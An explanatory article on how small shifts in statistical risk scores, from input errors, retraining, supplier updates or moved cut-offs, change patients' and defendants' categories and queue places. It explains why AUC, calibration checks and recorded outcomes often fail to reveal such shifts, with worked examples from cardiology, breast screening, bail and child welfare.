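# Small shifts in AI risk scores and rankings, and how they can be audited

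## How a small change in a score changes a risk category or a place in the queue

Risk scoring uses a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate how likely a stated bad outcome is for a particular person or case. Doctors use risk scores to decide who should take a preventive drug, and breast-screening programmes use them to pick out mammograms that need a closer look. The United States Department of Justice sorts federal prisoners by their estimated likelihood of rearrest, and child welfare agencies consult scores when deciding which families to investigate. The models range from equations that fit on a page to neural networks that process whole images.

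Institutions rarely act on the raw score. They either divide scores into categories, such as low, medium and high, or rank cases by score and give their limited staff or places to those at the top. Both procedures can turn a very small change in the score into a large change in how a person is treated. For example, if the high category begins at 20%, estimates of 19% and 21% lead to different treatment. Simple arithmetic can mostly show how many people such a change affects and whether the usual performance figures would reveal it.

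### A heart-risk calculator from input to action

American doctors use a calculator that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Its inputs, as Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, list them, are age, sex, two cholesterol readings, blood pressure, treatment for blood pressure or cholesterol, diabetes, smoking, body mass index and a measure of kidney function. The model is a set of equations known as PREVENT, and the score that comes out is a percentage. The 2026 American guideline divides the percentages with three cut-offs. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a summary for the American Heart Association, set out what a doctor should do in each category (a statin is a cholesterol-lowering drug):

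| Ten-year score | Category | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Advice on lifestyle; a statin is reasonable for some adults aged 30–59 |
| 3% to under 5% | Borderline | Consider a statin after discussion with the patient |
| 5% to under 10% | Intermediate | Start a statin, of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | High | Start a high-intensity statin |

If a woman scores 4.8%, her doctor should discuss statins with her and ask what she thinks, but at 5.1% the doctor should recommend a statin. The difference between the two scores is three extra events over ten years among a thousand women like her.

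The number is her risk score, which expresses how likely a stated bad outcome is. A risk category is the label for a range of scores, and a cut-off is the score at which one category ends and the next begins. Prioritisation, which this calculator does not involve, means ordering cases by score so that limited staff or places go to those at the top of the list.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) defines a risk score R as an approximation of the true risk, P(Y = 1 | X), which is the probability of the outcome Y given the inputs X. True risk depends on which inputs are used, so the same person can have a different true risk under a different set of inputs. Nobody can observe the true risk, only whether the outcome, such as a heart attack, happened.

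*The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), a critique of how public bodies validate risk tools, points out that every cut-off implies a judgement about which mistakes are worse. In the simplest version, treating a person with risk *p* is worthwhile when *p* times the harm of missing a case exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of treating needlessly. A cut-off of 5% therefore implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless prescription. At 7.5%, the cut-off in the previous American guideline, the ratio is about 12. If a software fault halves every score and doctors go on prescribing at 5%, they will prescribe only to people whose true risk is at least 10%, assuming the original scores were right. The implied ratio then falls from 19 to 9 without any committee having decided to change it.

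### Two ways for a score to be wrong

If somebody suspects that the woman's 4.8% is wrong, they may mean that it is not her true risk. Checking a model's scores for accuracy requires ground truth, which is what happened, or would have happened, to the people it scored. For a ten-year risk, that takes ten years of follow-up. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared PREVENT with real events by using a long-running American study that had enrolled its participants between 2000 and 2002 and then followed them. Of the 6,098 people in the analysis, 366 had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. In other settings, outcomes are incomplete as well as slow. For example, courts learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge granted bail. Statisticians use the term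 "selective labels" for outcomes that are recorded only when somebody made a particular decision.

Alternatively, 4.8% may not be the score that PREVENT gives for her age, blood pressure and other inputs. Checking this requires only a reference score, which is the score that the specified or earlier version of the model gives to the same case. PREVENT is a fixed set of equations, so anyone who has them and her inputs can quickly compute the reference score without knowing whether she will ever have a heart attack. An auditor can check many scores at once with a replay, which means running stored past cases through a new or rebuilt version of the model and comparing the scores. To test whether either kind of audit works, experimenters can insert an error on purpose, so that they know beforehand what the audit should find.

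Whether a score is accurate is a separate question from whether it is the score the system was meant to give. Before PREVENT, American doctors used a calculator called the pooled cohort equations. Even when computed correctly, its scores were far too high for the people in the long-running study. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues counted only 50 to 64 events for every 100 it predicted, depending on the category. If a clinic's software had accidentally multiplied those scores by 0.6, they would have been more accurate than the scores at neighbouring clinics. But the clinic would have been using a tool that nobody had approved, with no reason to expect the improvement to last.

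Agreement with a reference shows that a score matches what the specification or the old version would produce from the same inputs, but not that the score is true. Checking for this match is much easier than checking the score's truth, but it requires someone to have kept the inputs and either the specification or the old version. For a commercial product, the supplier may be the only one that has them.

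### Where shifts come from

A shift is a change in the scores a system gives to the same cases, or a gap between its scores and those in its specification. A case flips if its category changes between two versions of a system even though the case itself has not changed.

Wrong inputs are probably the most common cause of small shifts in a score. For example, a clerk copies last year's blood pressure, or a laboratory starts to report in different units. Scores based on images can also shift with the machine that takes the images. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 British women. It marked for recall (a further examination) 10.9% of the women whose images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, and 6.3% of those whose images came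 from the older model. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the machine, but the two models imaged different women, so differences between the women may explain some of it.

A coding error can make a computer calculate the wrong score from correct inputs, as happened with OxRec, a Dutch probation service tool for predicting reoffending. Mistakes in human procedures can have the same effect. PATTERN, which the Department of Justice uses to score federal prisoners, had faults in both its software and the staff procedures around it. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues report that these faults led to miscalculated scores for tens of thousands of people.

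Retraining changes scores even when nobody makes a mistake. When developers refit a model on newer data or from a different random start, they can get a model that is as accurate overall as the old one but scores some people differently. Predictive multiplicity is the existence of several equally accurate models that give different predictions for the same individual cases.

A supplier's update has a similar effect, but the institution using the model may know little about what changed. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored each of 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations with two versions of the same commercial product, which grades mammograms from 1 to 10. The newer version had a different architecture and additional training data. The share of examinations with the top grade rose only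 slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%.

The cut-off can move while every score stays where it was. The Department of Justice has repeatedly changed PATTERN's cut-offs, in one case partly to reduce racial disparities between the risk groups. In mammography the operator makes the choice. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*

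 puts differences in recall down to where the operator sets the cut-off and how the programme settles disagreements between readers, and not to the algorithm.

The population can also change while the model stays the same. Kelly and colleagues set the cut-offs for a live trial using images from about 2016, then ran the system in two London services in 2023 and 2024. By then, the machines, the readers' habits and the mix of cases had all changed. Higher scores among new people are not strictly a shift, because no individual case's score has changed. But the two look identical on a chart of monthly recall rates, so an auditor has to tell them apart.

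Finally, institutions change scores deliberately, often while making other changes. The 2026 cholesterol guideline introduced a new equation and lower cut-offs at the same time. Diao and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes using survey data on 24,199 people, weighted to represent 180 million American adults. The new equation with the old cut-off of 7.5% would have removed 10.4 million adults from the group taking or advised to take a statin. Lowering the cut-off to 5% brought back about 7.4 million, so the net reduction of 3.0 million understates the effect of each change.

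### Counting the people near a cut-off

Take 10,000 people and a high-risk category that starts at 20%. Suppose that 3% of them sit in each percentage point near the cut-off, so 300 people score between 18% and 19% and another 300 between 19% and 20%. An update now adds 2 points to every score. Everyone who stood between 18% and 20% crosses, which makes 600 people. In general,

number of flips ≈ N × f × d,

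where N is the number of people, f the share of them in each point near the cut-off, and d the size of the shift in points. If the high category held 1,500 people before, it now holds 2,100, and the staff who handle it have 40% more work. With several cut-offs the flips at each one add up. The formula is good only for small shifts, over which f stays roughly constant.

The formula's result depends on how many people score close to the cut-off, not on the model's overall accuracy. Institutions often set cut-offs where many people score, because a category that contains almost nobody is of little use to them.

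Shifts that differ at random from person to person also cause flips, but in both directions. If, for example, the changes are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the average size of a change is about 1.6 points. The formula then gives about 480 flips, with 240 people moving up and 240 moving down, so the size of the high category hardly changes. Larsen and colleagues found something close to this among 200 interval cancers, which are tumours found after a screening round had missed them. The old version of the software gave the top grade to 90 of the 200 and the new version to 89, but 23 cancers had moved into the top grade and 24 had dropped out.

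The heart calculator's net change also understates how many people got different advice. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues compared the old equation and cut-offs with the new ones and found that the share of people recommended a statin fell from 55.2% to 50.4%, a net drop of 291 people. But 506 people lost the recommendation and 215 gained it, so the advice changed for 721 people, or 12% of the total. Across all four risk categories, 29.4% of people changed category, nearly all to an adjacent one.

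Studies in other fields also find that flips cluster near the boundary. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) examines factory measurements that must reach a set quality index to pass. The median flip rate across 880 measured dimensions was zero, but about 8% of the dimensions had flip rates above 20%, and the high rates were close to the approval line. A closer parallel comes from medicine. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026), researchers retrained models that predict the risk of death 100 times. The neural networks gave the same patient quite different scores from one run to the next. Much of that variation was away from the cut-off of about 7%, where it changed no decision, though it could still matter to a doctor who reads the score itself.

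Larger shifts in scores can move most people out of a risk category. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* reports on 50,123 primary care patients in Tennessee. Replacing the old equation with PREVENT lowered their mean score from 7.5% to 3.6% and cut statin eligibility by 78.2% among those not yet on a statin. The drop of about four percentage points was large relative to the cut-off, which was only a few points above zero.

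### A queue with 500 places

Now let the same 10,000 people compete for 500 review places, which go to the highest scores. If every score rises by 2 points, nothing happens. The order is the same and so are the 500 people at the top. Halving every score would make no difference either, since any change that preserves the order preserves the list. (Rounding or capping the scores can break this, because it creates ties.)

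A shift that affects only one group's scores can change who gets a place. Suppose there are 500 places, the 500th person scores 40%, and each percentage point near that score contains 50 people, half from group A and half from group B. A fault then adds 2 points to every score in group B. This lifts 50 more people from B past 40%, but there are still only 500 places, so the score needed for a place rises to 41%. Group B gains 25 places and group A loses 25, although no score in group A has changed.

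The formula for the number of people pushed out is N × f × d × p(1 − p), where p is the share of people near the line who belong to the group with the shift. The number is largest when p is one half. Here it is 25, which is small compared with the 600 flips at the 20% cut-off, partly because fewer people score around 40%. But the harm falls on people whose own scores are correct, so someone who rechecked only those scores would find nothing wrong. Checking the workload wouldn't reveal the problem either, because staff carry out 500 reviews with or without the shift.

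A rating system for road damage shows that many risk categories can change while the ranking stays nearly the same. In *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026), moving the category boundaries by 5 points changed the category of 19.6% to 25.5% of potholes. Changing the weights in the formula changed 9.5% to 43.8% of the categories, but the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.954 with the old one. The paper concludes that prioritisation is not sensitive to the weights.

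If the repair crew can reach only the top few per cent of cases, a high rank correlation between two sets of scores doesn't mean that the crew would repair nearly the same cases under both. The correlation covers all cases, including the thousands at the bottom that nobody would have repaired anyway. If two sets of bell-shaped scores have a rank correlation of 0.954, roughly a quarter of the top 5% in one set falls outside the top 5% in the other. With 500 places for 10,000 cases, about 120 places would go to different cases.

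Even correct scores can leave a group underrepresented at the top of a queue. Petersen and colleagues show that when a model has less information about a group's members, their scores bunch around the group's average, so fewer of them reach the top of the list. Retraining that makes a model less certain about one group would have the same effect, even if the group's average score stayed the same.

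### AUC and average calibration

Institutions seldom report flips. They most often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 1 means the ordering is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than random.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 2 points to every score leaves each comparison between two people unchanged, so the AUC stays exactly the same even though 600 people change category. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which halving every score from a well-fitted model with three categories leaves the AUC at 1 but moves medium-risk people into the low category and high-risk people into the medium one.

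A model with a higher AUC can also put more people on the wrong side of a cut-off. In another of their examples, two models each rank ten people, five of whom go on to have the outcome. Counting from the lowest score, model A puts those five in positions 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10, and model B puts them in positions 1, 6, 7, 8 and 9. There are 25 ways to pair a person who has the outcome with one who does not. Model A orders 21 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.84, and model B orders 16, for an AUC of 0.64. With the cut-off in the middle and five people on either side, model A misplaces four people and model B misplaces two. Model B ranks one person who has the outcome lowest and one who does not highest, which puts nine pairs in the wrong order but only two people on the wrong side of the cut-off.

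The breast-screening trial had the same problem with real images. Kelly and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.98 both on the old mammograms and in the live services. However, at the cut-offs set in advance, the system marked 11.3% of women for recall in one service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers moved the cut-offs after about two weeks. The system ran silently, so it did not affect any woman's care. The two heart equations also have similar scores, 0.730 and 0.727, on a version of AUC for outcomes that occur over time. Yet switching from one equation to the other, with the new heart-risk cut-offs, put 29.4% of people in a different category.

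In a 2020 report, the Department of Justice called PATTERN racially neutral because its AUC was nearly equal for different racial groups. Equal AUCs cannot support that claim, because a fault that added 10 points to every Black prisoner's score would not change the order among Black prisoners, and so would not change their AUC. The department has since conceded that AUC is less useful for judging how a tool is used in practice, and it now publishes some figures for specific cut-offs. But Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that it continued to compare AUCs by race.

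A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed rates, so that about 20% of people scored at 20% have the outcome. Checking calibration can reveal a uniform shift. Adding 2 points to every score in a calibrated model makes the average prediction 2 points too high, and an analyst with enough outcomes will notice. Petersen and colleagues stress that calibration and ordering are independent. For example, a model that gives everyone the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling people apart.

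Opposite shifts in two groups can cancel out in the overall figures, though. Suppose the 10,000 people are split into two groups of 5,000, with the same spread of scores and a true average risk of 20% in each. A fault adds 2 points to the scores in one group and subtracts 2 points in the other. At the cut-off of 20%, 300 people move up and 300 move down. The high category stays the same size, and the average prediction is still 20%, which matches the outcome rate. Checking each score level separately hardly helps to detect the fault. Among people who now score 20%, about half have a true risk of 18% and half a true risk of 22%, so about 20% of them have the outcome, which matches their score.

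Checking calibration within each group reveals the fault, with 91 events for every 100 predicted in one group and 111 in the other. But the analyst has to know which groups to separate, and each group needs enough outcomes of its own. Petersen and colleagues tried such comparisons on records of 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia, but the uncertainty in the smaller groups was so great that they could draw almost no reliable conclusions about differences. A comparison with reference scores doesn't require the analyst to choose groups or collect outcomes, and it shows errors of +2 for one person and −2 for another on the day of the fault.

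## Why recorded outcomes rarely show that a score has shifted

A natural way for an institution to check whether its risk scores are still right is to test their calibration against what happened to the people it scored. It can do this without the supplier's code or an old version of the model.

Recorded outcomes depend on the institution's own decisions. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core problem: the data are collected under the same decision system that researchers hope to improve. Such data can make a faulty score look correct, or the reverse. Even complete, undistorted records often arrive too late, or cover too few people, to reveal a shift of two or three points.

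### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, take bail as their example, with a defendant's failure to return to court as the outcome. Let D be 1 if the judge releases and 0 if the judge detains. Let Y\* be 1 if the defendant would fail to appear after release, and 0 otherwise. The recorded outcome Y, in the form that *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) attributes to this line of work, is then

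Y = Y\* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0.

Released defendants are not a random sample, because judges try to release the people who will come back. An analyst wants P(Y = 1 | X), the risk given the recorded inputs X, but the court's data yield P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among people with those inputs whom a judge chose to release (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

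Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records and a tool correctly gives each a score of 32%. A coding error then lowers the score to 20%. The judges pay little attention to the tool. They detain 300 defendants because of something they notice in the courtroom, such as a threat to flee, and release the other 700.

| What the judge notices | Defendants | True risk | Would fail to appear if released | Released | Recorded failures |
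|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 700 | 20% | 140 | 700 | 140 |
| A threat | 300 | 60% | 180 | 0 | None |
| Total | 1,000 | 32% | 320 | 700 | 140 |

Of the 700 released defendants, 140 (20%) fail to appear. The faulty score matches this rate exactly, while the correct score of 32% would look 12 points too high, so an analyst who trusted the records would recommend keeping the faulty score. The records show only that the true rate for all 1,000 defendants lies between 14%, if none of the 300 detained defendants would have failed to appear, and 44%, if all of them would have.

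Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting it. If judges release one in five defendants under 21, each released defendant of that age counts five times, to stand in for the four in jail. This works if judges decide only on information that is in the data, but in the example they do not. All 1,000 defendants have the same record, so the analyst estimates a 70% chance of release for each and gives every released defendant a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The 700 now count as 1,000 and the 140 failures count as 200, so the rate is still 20%. No weights based on the records can correct the rate, because the records don't include the threat. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, such data only partly determine how well an algorithm would do.

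Reweighting also requires everyone to have some chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this condition often fails, even when the data contain everything the judge saw. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release them, the data contain no similar released defendants to weight more heavily, and a model can only extrapolate from people charged with other crimes.

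De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this problem in 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The county knows whether a referral led to a child's removal from home only if a call worker selected the case for investigation. In a partly simulated version of the data, the researchers set the true outcome to "no removal" for every case that call workers were not very likely to investigate. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the cases that call workers would confidently, and correctly, have dismissed, and tests on the investigated cases did not reveal this. In the real data, the model gave fairly low scores to the cases that call workers confidently dismissed, and the researchers found no sign of a serious error there, although the missing outcomes could have hidden one.

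In some databases, missing outcomes look the same as recorded ones. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical records that count every untested patient as healthy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are ill in each of two groups, and that doctors test everyone in the first group but a random half of the second. The records will show 200 ill patients in the first group and about 100 in the second. A tool that correctly gives every patient a 20% risk will appear to overstate the second group's risk by a factor of two. If a fault then halved that group's scores, they would roughly match the records and appear correct.

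A shift can also determine which outcomes are recorded. If a court detains everyone above a cut-off, and a fault pushes a low-risk defendant over it, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have come back to court. If a fault pulls a high-risk defendant under the cut-off, the court releases them and records any failure to appear. Scores that are too low are therefore easier to detect from bail outcomes than scores that are too high. In child welfare the opposite is true, because a score that is too low may mean that nobody investigates.

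Retraining on such records can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple example, adapted here to lending. Every applicant would repay, but 90% are of type A and 10% are of type B. The score is the estimated chance of repayment, and the model has one adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. Raising it raises the scores of type B and lowers those of type A. If the lender trains the model on everyone's outcomes, the best setting is zero, which gives all applicants a score of 50%. But if the number starts at any positive value, the lender accepts only type B and sees every loan repaid, so retraining raises the number to the maximum allowed. If that maximum is 3, type B scores about 95% and type A about 5%.

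The retrained model gives a score of 5% to nine-tenths of the applicants, all of whom would have repaid. The recorded loans don't reveal this error. On those loans the model appears accurate, predicting 95% repayment when the actual rate is 100%. The example depends on a model too crude to give both types a high score, and a realistic one would do less badly. But it shows that retraining on accepted cases can produce an error as large as the model's range permits, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the scores.

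### Decisions that change the outcome

In the bail example, the defendants' true risk stayed the same whatever the tool predicted, but many institutions calculate scores because they hope to change the outcome. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a 40% chance of an emergency admission within a year if nobody intervenes. A hospital sends nurses to visit everyone who scores above 15%, and the visits halve the risk. The tool correctly scores these patients at 40%, but the hospital records 200 admissions rather than 400, so the tool seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

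Suppose a fault halves these patients' scores to 20%. The scores are still above 15%, so the nurses still visit and the hospital still records 200 admissions, which matches the faulty score. The fault begins to do harm when the hospital runs short of nurses and sends them to the patients with the highest scores first. Patients with a true risk of 40% then wait behind patients correctly scored at 25%.

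The hospital could correct for the visits if it knew how much they helped. To find out, it would need to compare similar patients with and without a visit, but every patient above 15% gets a visit if the cut-off is strictly enforced. An estimate from another hospital might help if its patients and nurses are similar.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two purposes that a score can serve. The developers of Allegheny County's family screening tool wanted to estimate the risk to a child before the county stepped in. A bail tool is supposed to estimate what a defendant would do after release. Each score concerns what would happen under one decision, so the records can check it only for people who received that decision. The paper also reports Coston and colleagues' finding that ordinary training and testing underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond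 best to help. A later version of the model that learns from those records may give low scores to the people whom the programme was helping most.

Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for prediction that changes the population it describes. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that a model is performatively stable if it best fits the outcomes that its own use produces. The faulty score of 20% is stable in this sense because the hospital assigns 20%, sends the nurses, observes 20% and has no reason to change anything. If visits began at 30% instead, retraining would make the score alternate between 40% and 20%. A score of 40% would lead to visits and an observed rate of 20%. Retraining would then lower the score to 20%, which would end the visits and bring the rate back to 40%.

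Perdomo and colleagues proved earlier that retraining converges on a stable model under certain conditions. One condition is that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the population's outcomes. A cut-off violates that condition if many patients share the same score. Even when retraining does converge, the resulting model may not give the risk that patients would face without help.

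A defendant jailed because of a high score cannot miss a hearing in the ordinary sense and has few opportunities to commit a new offence. If an agency records such people as "no new offence", the defendants with the highest scores may appear to pose the least risk. Decisions can also help a prediction come true. If probation officers watch high scorers more closely, they will discover more breaches among them, which will help make a score that is too high look accurate.

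### Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

Courts usually cannot observe whether someone has committed another crime, only whether the police arrested them again, so tools for predicting reoffending are mostly trained and tested on re-arrests. Re-arrest is a proxy, meaning an outcome used in place of the one that matters, and a model can predict a proxy well but the real outcome badly.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known medical example, which Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019. An algorithm selected patients for extra care, and its evaluators used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Its scores were well calibrated to cost across racial groups. But Black patients typically incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients because they faced more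 barriers to getting care. When the researchers used more direct measures of health, they found large racial disparities in the scores. More cost data would not have exposed the problem, since the scores agreed with the costs.

A change in a proxy can also look like a shift in the scores, or hide a real one. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people on probation reoffend each year and the police catch half of them, so the re-arrest rate is 20%. The police then add patrols and catch 60%. The re-arrest rate rises to 24%, and an unchanged tool that gives these people 20% now looks 4 points too low, although nobody's behaviour has changed. If a software fault had added 4 points to the scores in the same year, the scores would have matched the re-arrest rate exactly.

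An update can improve a model's predictions of the proxy while making its predictions of the real outcome worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) simulated people whose arrests depended both on their behaviour and on how heavily the police patrolled their neighbourhood. One model predicted future arrests from past arrests alone, and another also used the neighbourhood. The second model was always better at predicting arrests, but it was worse at predicting actual offences when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour.

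If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one in the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to collect the same record. That person is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again. A supplier who added neighbourhood to an existing tool could therefore report a real gain in accuracy on re-arrests while making the scores a worse guide to reoffending, which is the risk judges care about.

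Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county, but they had to simulate the offences because no data set contains them. Their results show what can happen under stated assumptions about crime and policing, but not how often it happens. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that in medicine too, observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Researchers can check a model against several proxies, such as re-arrest and failure to appear, and gain some confidence if the results agree, although proxies that share a bias will also agree.

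### Waiting for the outcome

The Allegheny data record whether a child was removed from home within 730 days of the call, so a complete check of a score against that outcome takes at least two years.

Suppose the supplier releases a new version every January, and the January 2027 version introduces a fault. The first people with faulty scores complete their two years in January 2029, when the second replacement is due. By the time the analyst has these outcomes, the institution no longer uses the faulty version and staff have acted on all of its scores. If the institution didn't record which version produced each score, the analyst may also mix outcomes from before and after the fault.

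Other things change while an analyst waits for outcomes. Courts may close for some months, a new drug may come into use, or prosecutors may stop pursuing minor offences. Each can open a gap between predicted and observed rates without any change to the scores. An analyst who finds a gap after two years must work out which change caused it, and usually can't do so from the outcomes alone.

Analysts can use earlier outcomes, such as re-arrests within six months, but they then have to assume that early outcomes are a fixed share of later ones. Fewer events occur in that time, so they also need data on many more people.

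### How many outcomes a check needs

Assume now that every outcome is known, correct and unaffected by the decision. Chance still makes the observed rate differ from the true one. Suppose that a tool gives everyone in one score band 35% but that their true rate is 37%. With *n* people whose true rate is *p*, the observed rate typically misses the true one by about one standard error, which is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

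At rates near 35%, √(p(1 − p)) is about 0.48, so the standard error is about 0.48/√n. With 100 people this is nearly 5 points, more than twice the 2 points the analyst is looking for.

By convention, the analyst raises an alarm only if the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 35%. This keeps false alarms to 5% when the score is right. If the true rate were exactly 1.96 standard errors away, chance would put the observed rate beyond the alarm line only about half the time. To catch the fault 80% of the time, the true rate must be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. The analyst therefore needs

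0.02 = 2.8 × 0.48/√n,

which gives √n ≈ 67 and n ≈ 4,500. In general, for a gap of *d* between the score and the true rate,

n ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p)/d².

Because the gap is squared, halving it makes the required number four times as large. The following figures use a slightly more exact version of the formula, with the same 5% and 80%:

| Score shown | True rate | People needed in the band |
|---|---|---|
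| 35% | 55% | About 46 |
| 35% | 43% | About 290 |
| 35% | 37% | About 4,500 |
| 1% | 1.2% | About 20,500 |

The last row is for a rare outcome. A true rate of 1.2% instead of the predicted 1% means a fifth more events, which is proportionally a much bigger error than 37% instead of 35%. Yet the analyst needs 20,500 people to detect it, over four times as many, because only about 250 of them will have the outcome. To detect an error in this rare outcome as proportionally small as 37% instead of 35%, the analyst would need about 242,000 people.

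Errors that affect only a small group are similarly hard to detect. If the group makes up 5% of the band, the analyst needs 4,500 people from it, which requires 90,000 in the band. An agency with 300 people from the group can reliably detect only errors of about 8 points or more. An error that large at a cut-off could already have changed how a large part of the group was treated.

These numbers are for a single planned test. An analyst who tests ten bands at the 5% level will get a false alarm in at least one of them about 40% of the time, even if every score is right. Using a 0.5% level for each band brings that back to about 5%, but raises the number of people needed in each band from 4,500 to about 7,600. Checking every month also increases false alarms, so it too requires a stricter level and more people. If a fault moves all scores in the same direction, the analyst can combine the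 bands and reach 4,500 people much sooner, but this doesn't help if the fault raises some scores and lowers others.

If an agency scores 10,000 people a year and a tenth of them fall in the 35% band, it needs four and a half years to collect 4,500 people in that band. Following the last of them for two years brings the check to six and a half years. Using six-month outcomes shortens the follow-up, but if a third of the re-arrests happen by then, the check has to distinguish 11.7% from 12.3%. That takes about 18,500 people, or more than 18 years' intake.

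A comparison with a reference score needs no such sample.

### One person's outcome

A person who objects to a score usually has only one outcome to cite, and a single outcome can't prove a score wrong unless the score was 0% or 100%. If a prisoner with a score of 10% is released and reoffends, the score may still have been right, since one in ten people with that score would be expected to reoffend. Similarly, the tool predicts that four in ten prisoners with a score of 60% will never reoffend, so the score may also have been right for a prisoner who doesn't.

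A single outcome does give a little evidence about whether a score is wrong. Suppose the second man claims that a mistake doubled his score from 30% to 60%. He had a 70% chance of staying out of trouble if he is right and a 40% chance if the tool is right, so his clean record favours his claim by a factor of 1.75. If one such complaint in 20 is normally justified, that record raises the probability that his complaint is justified from 5% to about 8%. If the dispute is between scores of 35% and 37%, the outcome changes the odds by less than 6% either way. And if the score kept him in prison, no one can observe whether he would have stayed out of trouble after release.

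He would do better to challenge the inputs or the calculation, for instance if the file lists three convictions when he has two. He needs access to the file and the formula to do that.

### Where ordinary validation works

These obstacles vary greatly between uses. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it does not. Estimating the nutritional content of food is the second kind, because the estimate doesn't change the food. Selective labels and intervention effects don't arise in this case, but someone still has to measure the content correctly.

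Some risk scores can be tested fairly directly against recorded outcomes. Suppose a clinic predicts which patients will miss their appointments and runs the tool for a month without acting on its scores. Within weeks it will know whether each patient came, and with 50,000 appointments it can detect quite small errors in most score bands. Once the clinic starts sending extra reminders to high scorers, the outcomes test the original prediction less directly.

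Large errors can be visible even in imperfect data. If a model gives a score of 35% to people whose true rate is 55%, about 46 outcomes are enough to reveal the error. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can develop within hours. The tool missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it produced alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The evaluators could see this from hospital records, without the supplier's specification or an earlier version of the model.

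## Experiments on retrained, compressed and reworded models

Researchers can study shifts without waiting years for outcomes by giving the same cases to two versions of a model and counting how many results differ. Most of the experiments use data with known answers, so researchers can also check overall accuracy. It often hardly changes even when many individual results do. These experiments show how much can change unnoticed, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers decide what to alter and by how much.

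### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose that two models each sort ten former prisoners into high and low risk, and that we know who went on to reoffend.

| People | Reoffended | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Yes | High | High |
| 3 | Yes | Low | Low |
| 4 | Yes | High | Low |
| 5 | Yes | Low | High |
| 6 | No | Low | High |
| 7 | No | High | Low |
| 8, 9, 10 | No | Low | Low |

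Model A is wrong about people 3, 5 and 7, and model B is wrong about people 3, 4 and 6. Each model puts four people in the high category, misses two who reoffend and wrongly flags one who does not. Both have 70% accuracy and the same false positive and false negative rates, but they disagree about four of the ten people.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of such disagreement. They start from a baseline model, which is the one an institution would normally use. Its competitors are all models of the same type whose error rate is at most a small amount ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one competitor. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the institution switched to a single competitor. If h₀ is the baseline, h a competitor and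 n the number of people,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two models disagree about person i and 0 if they agree.

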